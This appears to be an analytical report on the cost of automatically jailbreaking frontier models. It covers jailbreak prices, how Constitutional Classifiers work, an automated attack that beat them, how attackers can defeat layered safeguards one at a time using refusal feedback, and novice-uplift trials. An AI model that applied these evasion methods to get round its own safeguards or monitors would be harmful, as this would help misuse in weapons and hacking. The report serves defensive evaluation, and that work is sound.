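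In a safety case, a developer therefore shouldn't assume that refusal training will delay misuse for long unless it has tested the model against automated attackers at least as good as those novices could obtain.

The institute has broken every system it has tested, including those that had made the most progress. Refusal training may still have a lot of room to improve, as the jump from 59% to 91.5% suggests, and a model that recognised harmful intent however a request was worded would be an excellent defence. But a model trained to refuse more of the attacks its developer knows about won't necessarily withstand software that looks for new ones.

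Refusing too much also hurts legitimate users. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30% of harmless requests involving advanced biology, GPT-5.5 about 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%. This makes the newer models much more useful to researchers. But the share of unsafe answers to the most severe biological requests rose from 3.9% with GPT-5.4 to 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the added usefulness was worth the extra unsafe answers depends largely on how many of them the classifiers would catch.

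Handling unsafe requests safely doesn't always conflict with answering harmless ones. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. But when a developer has to choose between the two aims, automated jailbreaking weakens the argument for stricter refusals. A biologist who gets a refusal may give up or switch to another company's model, while an automated attacker rewords the request. Making the model more cautious could then greatly hinder honest users while barely slowing determined attackers.

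## The price of an automated jailbreak on four frontier models

Someone whose jailbreaking software fails against one company's model can try it on another's. To measure how much the choice of model matters, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2026 and estimated what a universal jailbreak would cost for each (Timm et al.). The estimates were about $58 for the weakest model and over $14,200 for the two strongest, which may not be breakable this way at all.

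### The same attacks on every model

The researchers assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half are for technical details that have little legitimate use, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. Without a jailbreak, the models almost never answered them, even when asked ten times. Grok 4.5 did worst, giving harmful answers to 15 of the 360.

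The attacks came from a library of 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. Software can combine these techniques in more than 100 million ways, and it picked 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced tester put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work, without tailoring them to any model or field.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers dropped weak combinations early. They kept a combination only if it worked on at least four of eight requests in a field and then on at least half of 24 new ones. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 54.

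Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied, addressed the actual request and contained enough of the expected harmful detail, but not whether it was correct. Measured against human judgements of 600 answers, the graders wrongly passed 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than reported.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random tries | From 500 expert-guided tries | Average cost by random search |
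|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The security company F5 also ranked Fable 5 highest and Grok 4.5 lowest for security in *AI Insights August 2026*.

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result in saying that an attack found for $58 worked on Grok 4.5 in every field. Even the expert found no biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5, after finding ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

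Filters outside the models may explain much of this. When the testers asked for biological help without a jailbreak, filters on all four services stopped at least 80% of the requests before the model wrote anything. When they asked for hacking help, Fable 5's filters stopped every request and GPT-5.6 Sol's stopped most, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped none. But GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood attacks seeking help with chemical weapons, even though its filters had stopped almost none of the requests made without a jailbreak. Its refusal training, or checks on what it writes, must have stopped those attacks.

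### How FAR.AI calculated the prices

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing the total cost of random search on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. They imply total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the researchers also estimated what a careful buyer would spend to get it. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. Survivors get a longer test of about 100 requests, and the search stops at the first one that passes. The cost is roughly

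price per test × tests per combination × combinations tried × allowance for near-duplicates

As a made-up example, suppose a test costs two cents and one combination in ten survives the short test. The attacker then runs an average of about 17.5 tests per combination. If one combination in 50 is universal, finding one costs 50 × 17.5 × $0.02, or $17.50. The cost is higher when many of the successful combinations are versions of the same idea, because the model then has fewer separate weaknesses for the attacker to find.

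By this method, a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 for chemical weapons and $206 for hacking, excluding biology. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* prices hacking with Grok 4.5 at only $24, apparently using the simple average. Hacking is Grok's cheapest field by that method but its most expensive, apart from biology, by the first. The exact prices deserve little weight, but the order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

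The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit rather than a measured price. If more than about three in every 1,000 combinations worked on Fable 5, a random search of 1,000 would have had a greater than 95% chance of finding at least one. FAR.AI calculated what a search would cost at that rate. The true price could be much higher, and possibly no combination works. The figure is also $14,200 for biological weapons on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it depends more on the size of the test than on the strength of a model's defences.

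All these prices cover fees for using the model, but not the work of building FAR.AI's software or the cost of replacing banned accounts. That makes them a reasonable guide to what a low-skill actor would pay once someone else had built and shared such software.

### What an expert adds to random search

With half as many tries, the expert found about six times as many universal jailbreaks as random search did for Grok 4.5, and 13 times as many for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Per try, the expert succeeded about 12 times as often on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

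A human expert still clearly does better than a program that picks techniques at random and learns nothing from failure. A better program could probably close much of the gap, because the expert mostly stuck to techniques with a good record, and a programmer could build the same preferences into a tool. Timm and colleagues also found that the expert and random search did best against the same models in the same fields, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order). The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently, without finding new kinds.

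The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more fields. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, suggests in an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*) that people are still better than automated search at spotting patterns that generalise. A narrower jailbreak is often enough for misuse, though, because someone building ransomware rarely needs help with explosives as well.

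On the two weaker models, skill mainly saves attackers money they could easily afford. An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak in one field, and random search can find it for a few hundred dollars. On Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the test doesn't measure how much skill helps, because the expert found nothing either. People who adapt their attacks to the model do better. The UK AI Security Institute's testers, who had privileged access, often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6's safeguards against hacking, and Gleave says that a determined expert needs weeks to break the strongest hosted models.

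### Newer models

These prices date from July 2026, and there are newer models from OpenAI and Google. The security company Gray Swan tests these newer models by measuring the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, this happened in 5.7% of attempts on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody can convert these rates into prices, because getting one answer is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. Models also differed widely in a public competition that Gray Swan held in November, where the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on the hardest model to 11.4% on the easiest.

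### The cheapest model that is good enough

If several models can do a job, an attacker will probably use the one that is cheapest to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that people refused by one model will try others until they succeed, settle for something less severe, or attract enough attention to get caught. The barrier to a harmful task is then the lowest price of jailbreaking any model capable of it.

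For a hacking task that all four models could do, the barrier is $58, the average price of jailbreaking Grok 4.5. It would still be $58 if Anthropic made Fable 5 a hundred times harder to break. If xAI brought Grok 4.5 up to Anthropic's standard, the barrier would rise only to $278, the price for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It would pass $14,200 only if Google improved its safeguards too.

This argument holds only if the weaker model is capable enough for the harmful task. FAR.AI didn't test whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help someone, so its prices don't show which harmful tasks Grok 4.5 can support. Strong safeguards on a more capable model still protect against misuse for tasks that only that model can do.

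The cost of a jailbreak also differs between fields. For biological weapons, none of the four models was cheap to jailbreak with random search, so no single developer's weak safeguards undermined the others', at least against this kind of attack.

Attackers also need to know which model is weak, and they can learn this from the leaderboard. FAR.AI withheld the details of successful attacks from the public and warned the companies in advance, but the ranking is useful to attackers even without those details. Publishing it still seems worthwhile, because people who trade jailbreaks can probably work out the ranking themselves, while customers and governments would find that much harder.

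### Models with no guard at all

Open-weight models are even easier to jailbreak. Gleave says FAR.AI has broken each leading open-weight model within a few hours. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports raising that model's rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%.

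Some open-weight models will help with many harmful tasks without a jailbreak. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a test of 15 such models by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. Arena gave them 735 harmful requests taken from real conversations, covering hacking, scams and invasions of privacy. On average, the models complied with about 15% of requests on a single try and with 28.8% at least once in five tries. Compliance ranged across models from 3.6% to 44.2% of runs.

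Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware avoids account monitoring. FAR.AI left these models out of the first version of its leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them.

A jailbreak of a guarded model therefore adds only what that model can do and unguarded models can't. That difference depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a broad index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The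 State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the general lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

In hacking, open-weight models seem to lag by more than Raschka's three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, bases the estimate in its title on GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months in July and thinks it has broadly held. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models did about equally well on three new test networks. Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi's weights in November, about five months later.

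The earlier made-up example shows why a short lag makes jailbreaks matter less without making anyone safer. Of the 1,000 people who try each year, 180 get help through an automated jailbreak, which raises their chance of success from 0.2% to 1%. Suppose a free open-weight model already raises the chance to 0.8%. The jailbreak then raises those 180 people's chance by only another 0.2 percentage points, which adds 0.36 harmful events a year instead of 1.44. But all 1,000 people can use the open-weight model, which adds six events a year.

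### What a few months' lead may contain

Even with a short lead, frontier models may be the only ones with the most dangerous abilities, because progress is uneven. AISI recorded unusually large jumps in its tests of long hacking tasks in spring 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. After a jump like that, a model five months behind may be unable to complete an attack that the leading model can. If the open-weight model in the example raised the chance of success only to 0.3%, the jailbreak would add 1.26 events a year, nearly as many as if no open-weight model existed.

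The lags measured so far also provide little evidence about the lag in biology. A model that is three months behind on a broad index could be much further behind, or hardly behind at all, in the knowledge needed to grow a virus.

A lead also gives defenders time. AISI treats the gap as advance notice of when an ability will be available without a closed model's protections. If safeguards hold for those months, software companies can find and fix flaws before most attackers have comparable help. A cheap automated jailbreak would take that time away. Even five months may not be enough, since Gleave says hospitals can take over a year to install fixes. Extra time is worth less in biology because, as he also points out, people can't rewrite the human genome to resist viruses the way they can rewrite vulnerable software.

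The case for guarding the leading models is therefore strongest just after a large jump in ability and weakens as open-weight models catch up.

### Would a minimum standard close the gap?

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the leaderboard. Under the standard, frontier developers should have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the kinds in its library can reliably get usable help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons. Developers can meet it with publicly described defences that some of their competitors already use, such as monitors that read a model's reasoning and filters on requests and answers. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails has a weakness ordinary engineering could have prevented, though passing doesn't prove a model secure. FAR.AI suggests in its launch post that governments could require the standard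 for the AI they buy.

The standard would probably improve the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a lot. Both already resist biological jailbreaks much better than other jailbreaks, which suggests that their developers know how to build stronger safeguards but haven't applied them as widely. Gleave doubted for most of a decade that anyone could make models robust to attack, but now thinks defenders have the advantage in stopping models from giving detailed harmful help over a long conversation.

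Progress may be slow, though. The strongest safeguards in the test followed more than a year of work, and developers disagree about which jailbreaks are serious. Gleave says one company told FAR.AI that fixing a severe universal jailbreak wasn't on its roadmap, while another gave a similar one top priority. Strict filters also inconvenience honest users. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it classified the question as biology and switched to a weaker model. Such broad filtering is even harder to justify for hacking, where malicious code can look much like ordinary system software and programmers are among the best customers.

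The biggest gap in the first version of the standard is attacks that adapt to their target, which FAR.AI excluded because running them across the whole test would have been too expensive. A good automated attacker would adapt, as the one Davies and colleagues used against Anthropic's classifiers did. A developer could therefore meet the standard by blocking combinations of known techniques and still be vulnerable to such a tool. FAR.AI plans to make the standard stricter over time.

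The standard also sets the same minimum for all frontier models, however capable they are. A minimum that is adequate for this year's models may be too low for next year's. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to decide how safeguards should strengthen as models become more capable.

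Gleave expects that if all American developers adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. Even if every company with a hosted model met the standard, it could raise the price of misuse only for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

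## Constitutional Classifiers and the value of layered safeguards

FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, and the filters around the model are probably a large part of the reason. Anthropic calls this system of filters Constitutional Classifiers and has published tests of several versions, which show how much protection they give, how much computing they add, and how often they wrongly refuse questions.

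### From written rules to a classifier

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic turns such rules into training data. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category in the constitution. Software then translates and rewords them, and a model generates new attacks based on known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on this data, along with harmless questions so that they learn not to block too much. If a new danger appears, the company can add a rule and generate new examples.

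The first version of Constitutional Classifiers had one classifier for requests and another for answers. After each token (a word or part of a word) the model wrote, the answer classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points.

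In the public challenge of February 2025, people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system and found one universal jailbreak, plus a second that Anthropic considered borderline. Four participants got through all eight questions, but only in the last two of the seven days.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could study a fixed target.

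### What changed in January 2026

The first version judged requests and answers separately. Some answers look harmless to a reader who hasn't seen the request, and testers found jailbreaks that exploited this. These jailbreaks often made the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. This gap suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's capability less.

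*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes. The first is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request that prompted it. This made jailbreaks harder to find but takes 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers.

To save money, a cheap classifier checks everything first and passes whatever looks suspicious to a more expensive one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead only to a closer check.

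They then replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe, which uses the model's own activations, the numbers it computes for each token on the way to choosing the next word. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange seems. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one mid-sized model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running even a small separate model.

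In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On a set of old jailbreak attempts, a probe and a classifier together caught more than either did alone. The two tended to make different mistakes, even though Anthropic had trained them on the same kind of data.

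The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Testers' attempts | Found per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Share of user traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
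| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in efficiency. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, which is little enough for a developer to check every conversation.

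The reduction in false alarms is less clear. Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% in the original study to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for their own comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Still, 0.05% is low, at one request in 2,000, and some of those requests may really have been harmful.

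The robustness figures rest on very few discoveries, so they don't show that adding the probe made the system harder to break. At the old design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries were independent, they would have had roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the three newer designs as a group improved on the old one is stronger, since testers found eight high-risk jailbreaks in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate.

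Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours. That is encouraging, but bounty hunters had also found none for the previous design, and experts outside the bounty programme later succeeded, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### The automated attack of February 2026

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported a fully automated attack that beat Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries.

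The $330 does not include the months that the UK AI Security Institute's experts spent inventing the attack. A researcher at a leading AI company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The institute's accounts were also exempt from bans, while an ordinary account that triggered the classifiers as often would probably have lost access. The institute identifies the classifiers it attacked by their record in the 2025 challenge, so the result may not apply to the version with probes.

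The exemption from bans seems the more lasting of these limits. If whoever pays for the development shares the software, later users pay only for the queries, but each would still need accounts that stay open long enough to run the attack. The institute withheld its code and some details to make such sharing less likely. Anthropic and OpenAI have added defences against this attack.

### When layers multiply the attacker's work

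Anthropic combines its classifiers with other defences. It says that no single safeguard on Fable 5 is perfect but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. The difficulty depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same attacks and on how many tries the attacker gets.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the basic arithmetic. If layer i misses an attack with probability mᵢ, and the layers fail independently, the chance that the attack gets past all n of them is

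m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1%, and three miss 0.1%.

This holds only if each layer can block a request by itself. If a request is blocked only when both layers flag it, the attacker has to get past just one of them, and two layers that each miss 10% together miss 19%. Running a check that uses little compute before one that uses more carries this risk, because the second classifier never receives what the first one misses. Anthropic reduces the risk by making the probe that runs first flag exchanges readily, so that it passes on about 110 for every one that the system finally refuses.

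Layers rarely fail independently. A request that gets past one classifier is often unusual in a way that will get it past the next. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, together they miss 1%. If the second instead misses half of the attacks that get past the first, together they miss 5%. Layers can also fail together because of a fault in the software that connects them. Sharma and colleagues received a report of a universal jailbreak that turned out to be such a fault. The system had kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier signaled it to stop.

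A newer layer shows how hard it is to judge in advance whether safeguards will fail independently. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after it replies. On Fable 5, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026 and says it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Its failures must therefore sometimes differ from theirs, even though a jailbreak that has just fooled the model might seem likely to fool its assessment too. A 1% false-alarm rate would be far too high for blocking requests, but it is acceptable for deciding which conversations to review.

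### When the costs only add

Multiplying the probabilities of getting past each layer applies to a single attempt. A persistent attacker may be able to work on one layer until they get past it, keep what worked, and move on to the next. The total number of attempts needed is then the sum of the attempts for each layer, rather than the product.

Suppose that each layer stops 90% of fresh attempts. The table shows how many attempts an attacker would need on average.

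| Layers | If one attempt must beat every layer at once | If the attacker can beat them one at a time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40 |

Real attacks probably fall between the two columns. A change that gets a request past one layer may make another layer more likely to flag it, or may make the model's answer worse, as the drop in Claude Opus 4's science score suggests. The attacker then has to start again on a layer that seemed beaten. Designers can make such conflicts more likely by choosing layers that use different information, such as a classifier that reads the text and a probe that uses the model's activations.

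When an attacker's total cost is the sum of the costs of beating each layer, most of the protection comes from the strongest layer. If three layers cost $10, $20 and $330 to beat, the attacker pays $360. Doubling the cost of beating the weakest layer raises that to only $370. A developer that counts its layers without measuring how strong each one is could easily think it is much safer than it is.

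Limiting the number of attempts makes layers more valuable. Suppose the developer closes an account after 20 failed attempts. With one layer that misses 10% of attempts, the attacker has an 88% chance of success before the account closes. With two independent layers like this, the chance is 18% if a single attempt has to beat both, but 61% if the attacker can work on them one at a time.

### What to tell a blocked user

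To work on one layer at a time, an attacker must find out which layer stopped a request. The safest policy is therefore to give the same reply whichever layer blocked it, and never to show how close the request came to passing, since that would also help the attacker. American and British government testers found weaknesses faster when Anthropic gave them direct access to its classifiers' scores.

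But withholding the details won't stop every attacker. The institute's attack succeeded even though the only feedback was whether the system had blocked each request. A developer can't easily hide that from users, so it also has to limit how many times they can try.

Checks that run after the reply give an attacker less to learn from. If self-assessment leads to a review the next day, the attacker doesn't know while sending messages which ones will trigger it. But delayed checks come too late to stop an attacker who needs only one answer.

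Vague refusals are also hard on honest users. A biologist who knows that a biology filter blocked a question can reword it, report the mistake or apply for vetted access, but may not know what went wrong if the refusal is generic. A reasonable compromise would be to give full explanations to vetted customers and let everyone else ask for a human review. That would slow attackers who depend on quick feedback, though it would also make ordinary users wait.

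### Automated attackers on the developer's side

Developers can use automated attackers too. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bounty hunters combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached the goal on 6 October, about three months early, after comparing the system with bounties that ran from April to September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the system produced its results within 48 hours.

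The system is called Anvil and runs on Claude. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西, reports that Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than people had in 23 of 24 biology tests and tied in the other. In one of the bounties, people had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions. The article also reports that Anvil got past the safeguards in all 24 of its hacking tests, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours on each.

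In a separate test of whether models leak their private reasoning, Anvil found the first serious leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. If jailbreaking tools became similarly efficient, they would generate far fewer blocked requests for account monitoring to detect.

These results are good news for Anthropic's testing but worrying for its safeguards. FAR.AI's random search found nothing on Fable 5, but Anvil's results suggest that a better program can break strong defences within hours. Although Anthropic controls Anvil, a skilled outsider might be able to build something similar on another capable model.

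The developer does have a head start, because it can attack a new model for weeks before release without risking a ban, and retrain the classifiers on whatever it finds. Outside testers also help. Davies describes how the institute's red team has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix vulnerabilities.

AI can also take over some of the repair work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in models. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues list compliance with jailbreaks among the failures that suit this approach, because public tests can measure it. Doing well on a public test is easier than stopping an attacker looking for new jailbreaks, so this is only modest evidence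 that automated repair would keep up with a good automated attacker.

### Can repair outpace discovery?

Suppose that an attacker needs d hours to find a new jailbreak after each repair, and that the developer needs r hours to notice the jailbreak and fix it. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

r / (r + d)

If discovery takes three and a half hours, as in Anvil's slowest hacking test, and repair takes a day, the attacker has a working jailbreak 87% of the time. Cutting the repair time to two hours lowers this to 36%, which would still be enough for most purposes. But if earlier repairs have made the model robust enough that the next discovery takes 30 days, the attacker has a working jailbreak only about 3% of the time, even if repairs take a day.

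The most important question is whether each repair makes the next jailbreak harder to find. A developer can measure this by running the same automated attacker after every round of retraining. If the time to the next jailbreak grows from hours to days to weeks, the repairs are working. If it stays at three hours, the developer is only removing individual jailbreaks while very many remain. The institute suspects that better classifiers alone may not be enough to stop its attack, because the attack is a general method rather than a single flaw that a developer can patch.

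It also matters whether the developer's tool finds the same weaknesses as outsiders' tools. Anvil's score of 23 out of 24 compares the severity of the worst jailbreaks found, so it doesn't show how many of the bounty hunters' jailbreaks Anvil would also have found. Anthropic could test this by retraining a classifier only on Anvil's discoveries and trying the bounty hunters' jailbreaks on it. If most still worked, outsiders would probably keep finding weaknesses that Anvil missed.

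Noticing a jailbreak could take longer than fixing it. The new classifier that Anthropic described in 2025 took less than an hour to build, but the company can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. Someone who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it sparingly might go unnoticed for months. The developer's own automated tool helps with this only if it finds the same jailbreak independently.

Repairs also have to leave the model useful. The new classifier for Fable 5 in June 2026 caused more false alarms in routine coding, and a developer that made such a repair every week could block a lot of legitimate work. Cunningham and colleagues kept refusals at about one request in 2,000 with a classifier they had time to tune. It is unclear whether a developer can keep them that low while retraining every day against an automated attacker.

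## Trials of what novices can do with a frontier model

If automated attackers find jailbreaks faster than developers can fix them, the harm depends on what a novice can do with a jailbroken model. The jailbreak may make the model's answers worse, and even good answers may be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory or broken into a network. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

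### Does a jailbreak spoil the answers?

A model may perform worse when it has to follow a jailbreak's complicated instructions while answering a question, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. This loss can be large, as it was when earlier jailbreaks lowered Claude Opus 4's science scores. A developer might hope that it would limit the damage from a successful jailbreak.

For the strongest models, that hope now looks weak. In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reported running 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models at Anthropic. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty hunters and expert testers. The models answered five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, and the researchers calculated

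loss = 1 − (score with the jailbreak / score without it)

The table shows the weakest model and the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. The jailbroken scores are averages over all 28 jailbreaks.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biology relevant to weapons | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
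| Virology troubleshooting | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DNA cloning | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |
| Average loss | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

Most of Opus 4.6's 7.7% average loss comes from the cloning questions, where jailbreaking lowered its score by about a quarter. On the other four sets, its score fell by about 3.5% on average. The jailbroken model still beat an unjailbroken Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets, so an attacker may do better with a jailbroken strong model than with a weaker one that needs no jailbreak.

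The loss of performance could still be large for the jailbreaks that matter most, since most of the 28 can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Some of the more complicated ones evaded a classifier in 52% to 92% of attempts but reduced the model's performance by about a third. However, the automated attack that Davies and colleagues reported in February 2026 evaded the classifier in 92% to 100% of attempts and reduced performance by less than 5%.

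Jailbreaks may weaken a model more on long tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues took a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training and ran it as an agent, a system that uses tools and works through many steps by itself. Nine jailbreaks reduced its performance on 30 open-ended biology tasks by an average of 40%, perhaps because small mistakes build up over many steps. But the loss ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, and an attacker whose software can try many jailbreaks will keep one that causes little loss, provided it also gets past the safeguards. The model also followed the jailbreaks only part of the time, so a real monitor would have flagged much of its work. But a skilled attacker might adapt the jailbreaks to agents better than the researchers did. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 seemed to leave the model's hacking abilities intact.

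Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume in a safety case that a jailbreak will make a frontier model much less capable. A developer that wants to claim a large loss of capability should measure it for the specific model, jailbreak and task.

The advice seems sound, though the evidence for it is fairly narrow. All the models are from one company, and choosing an answer from a list is easier than writing a procedure that works. Lucky guesses also hide some of the loss, because GPQA has four options per question and a model that only guesses gets about 25%. If only accuracy above that level is counted, Haiku 4.5's loss on GPQA is 64% instead of 39%, but Opus 4.6's is only 7.6% instead of 5.5%. The researchers also tried ten ways of phrasing each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak, which a beginner probably wouldn't do but an automated tool could.

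A good jailbreak of a strong model gives the user nearly all of the model's ability to answer questions. Trials in which novices use models with some safeguards switched off are therefore a reasonable guide to how much such a jailbreak would help a novice.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off.

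Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless virus and resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure of success was finishing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without AI (6.6%) finished all three.

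Too few people finished in either group to show that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

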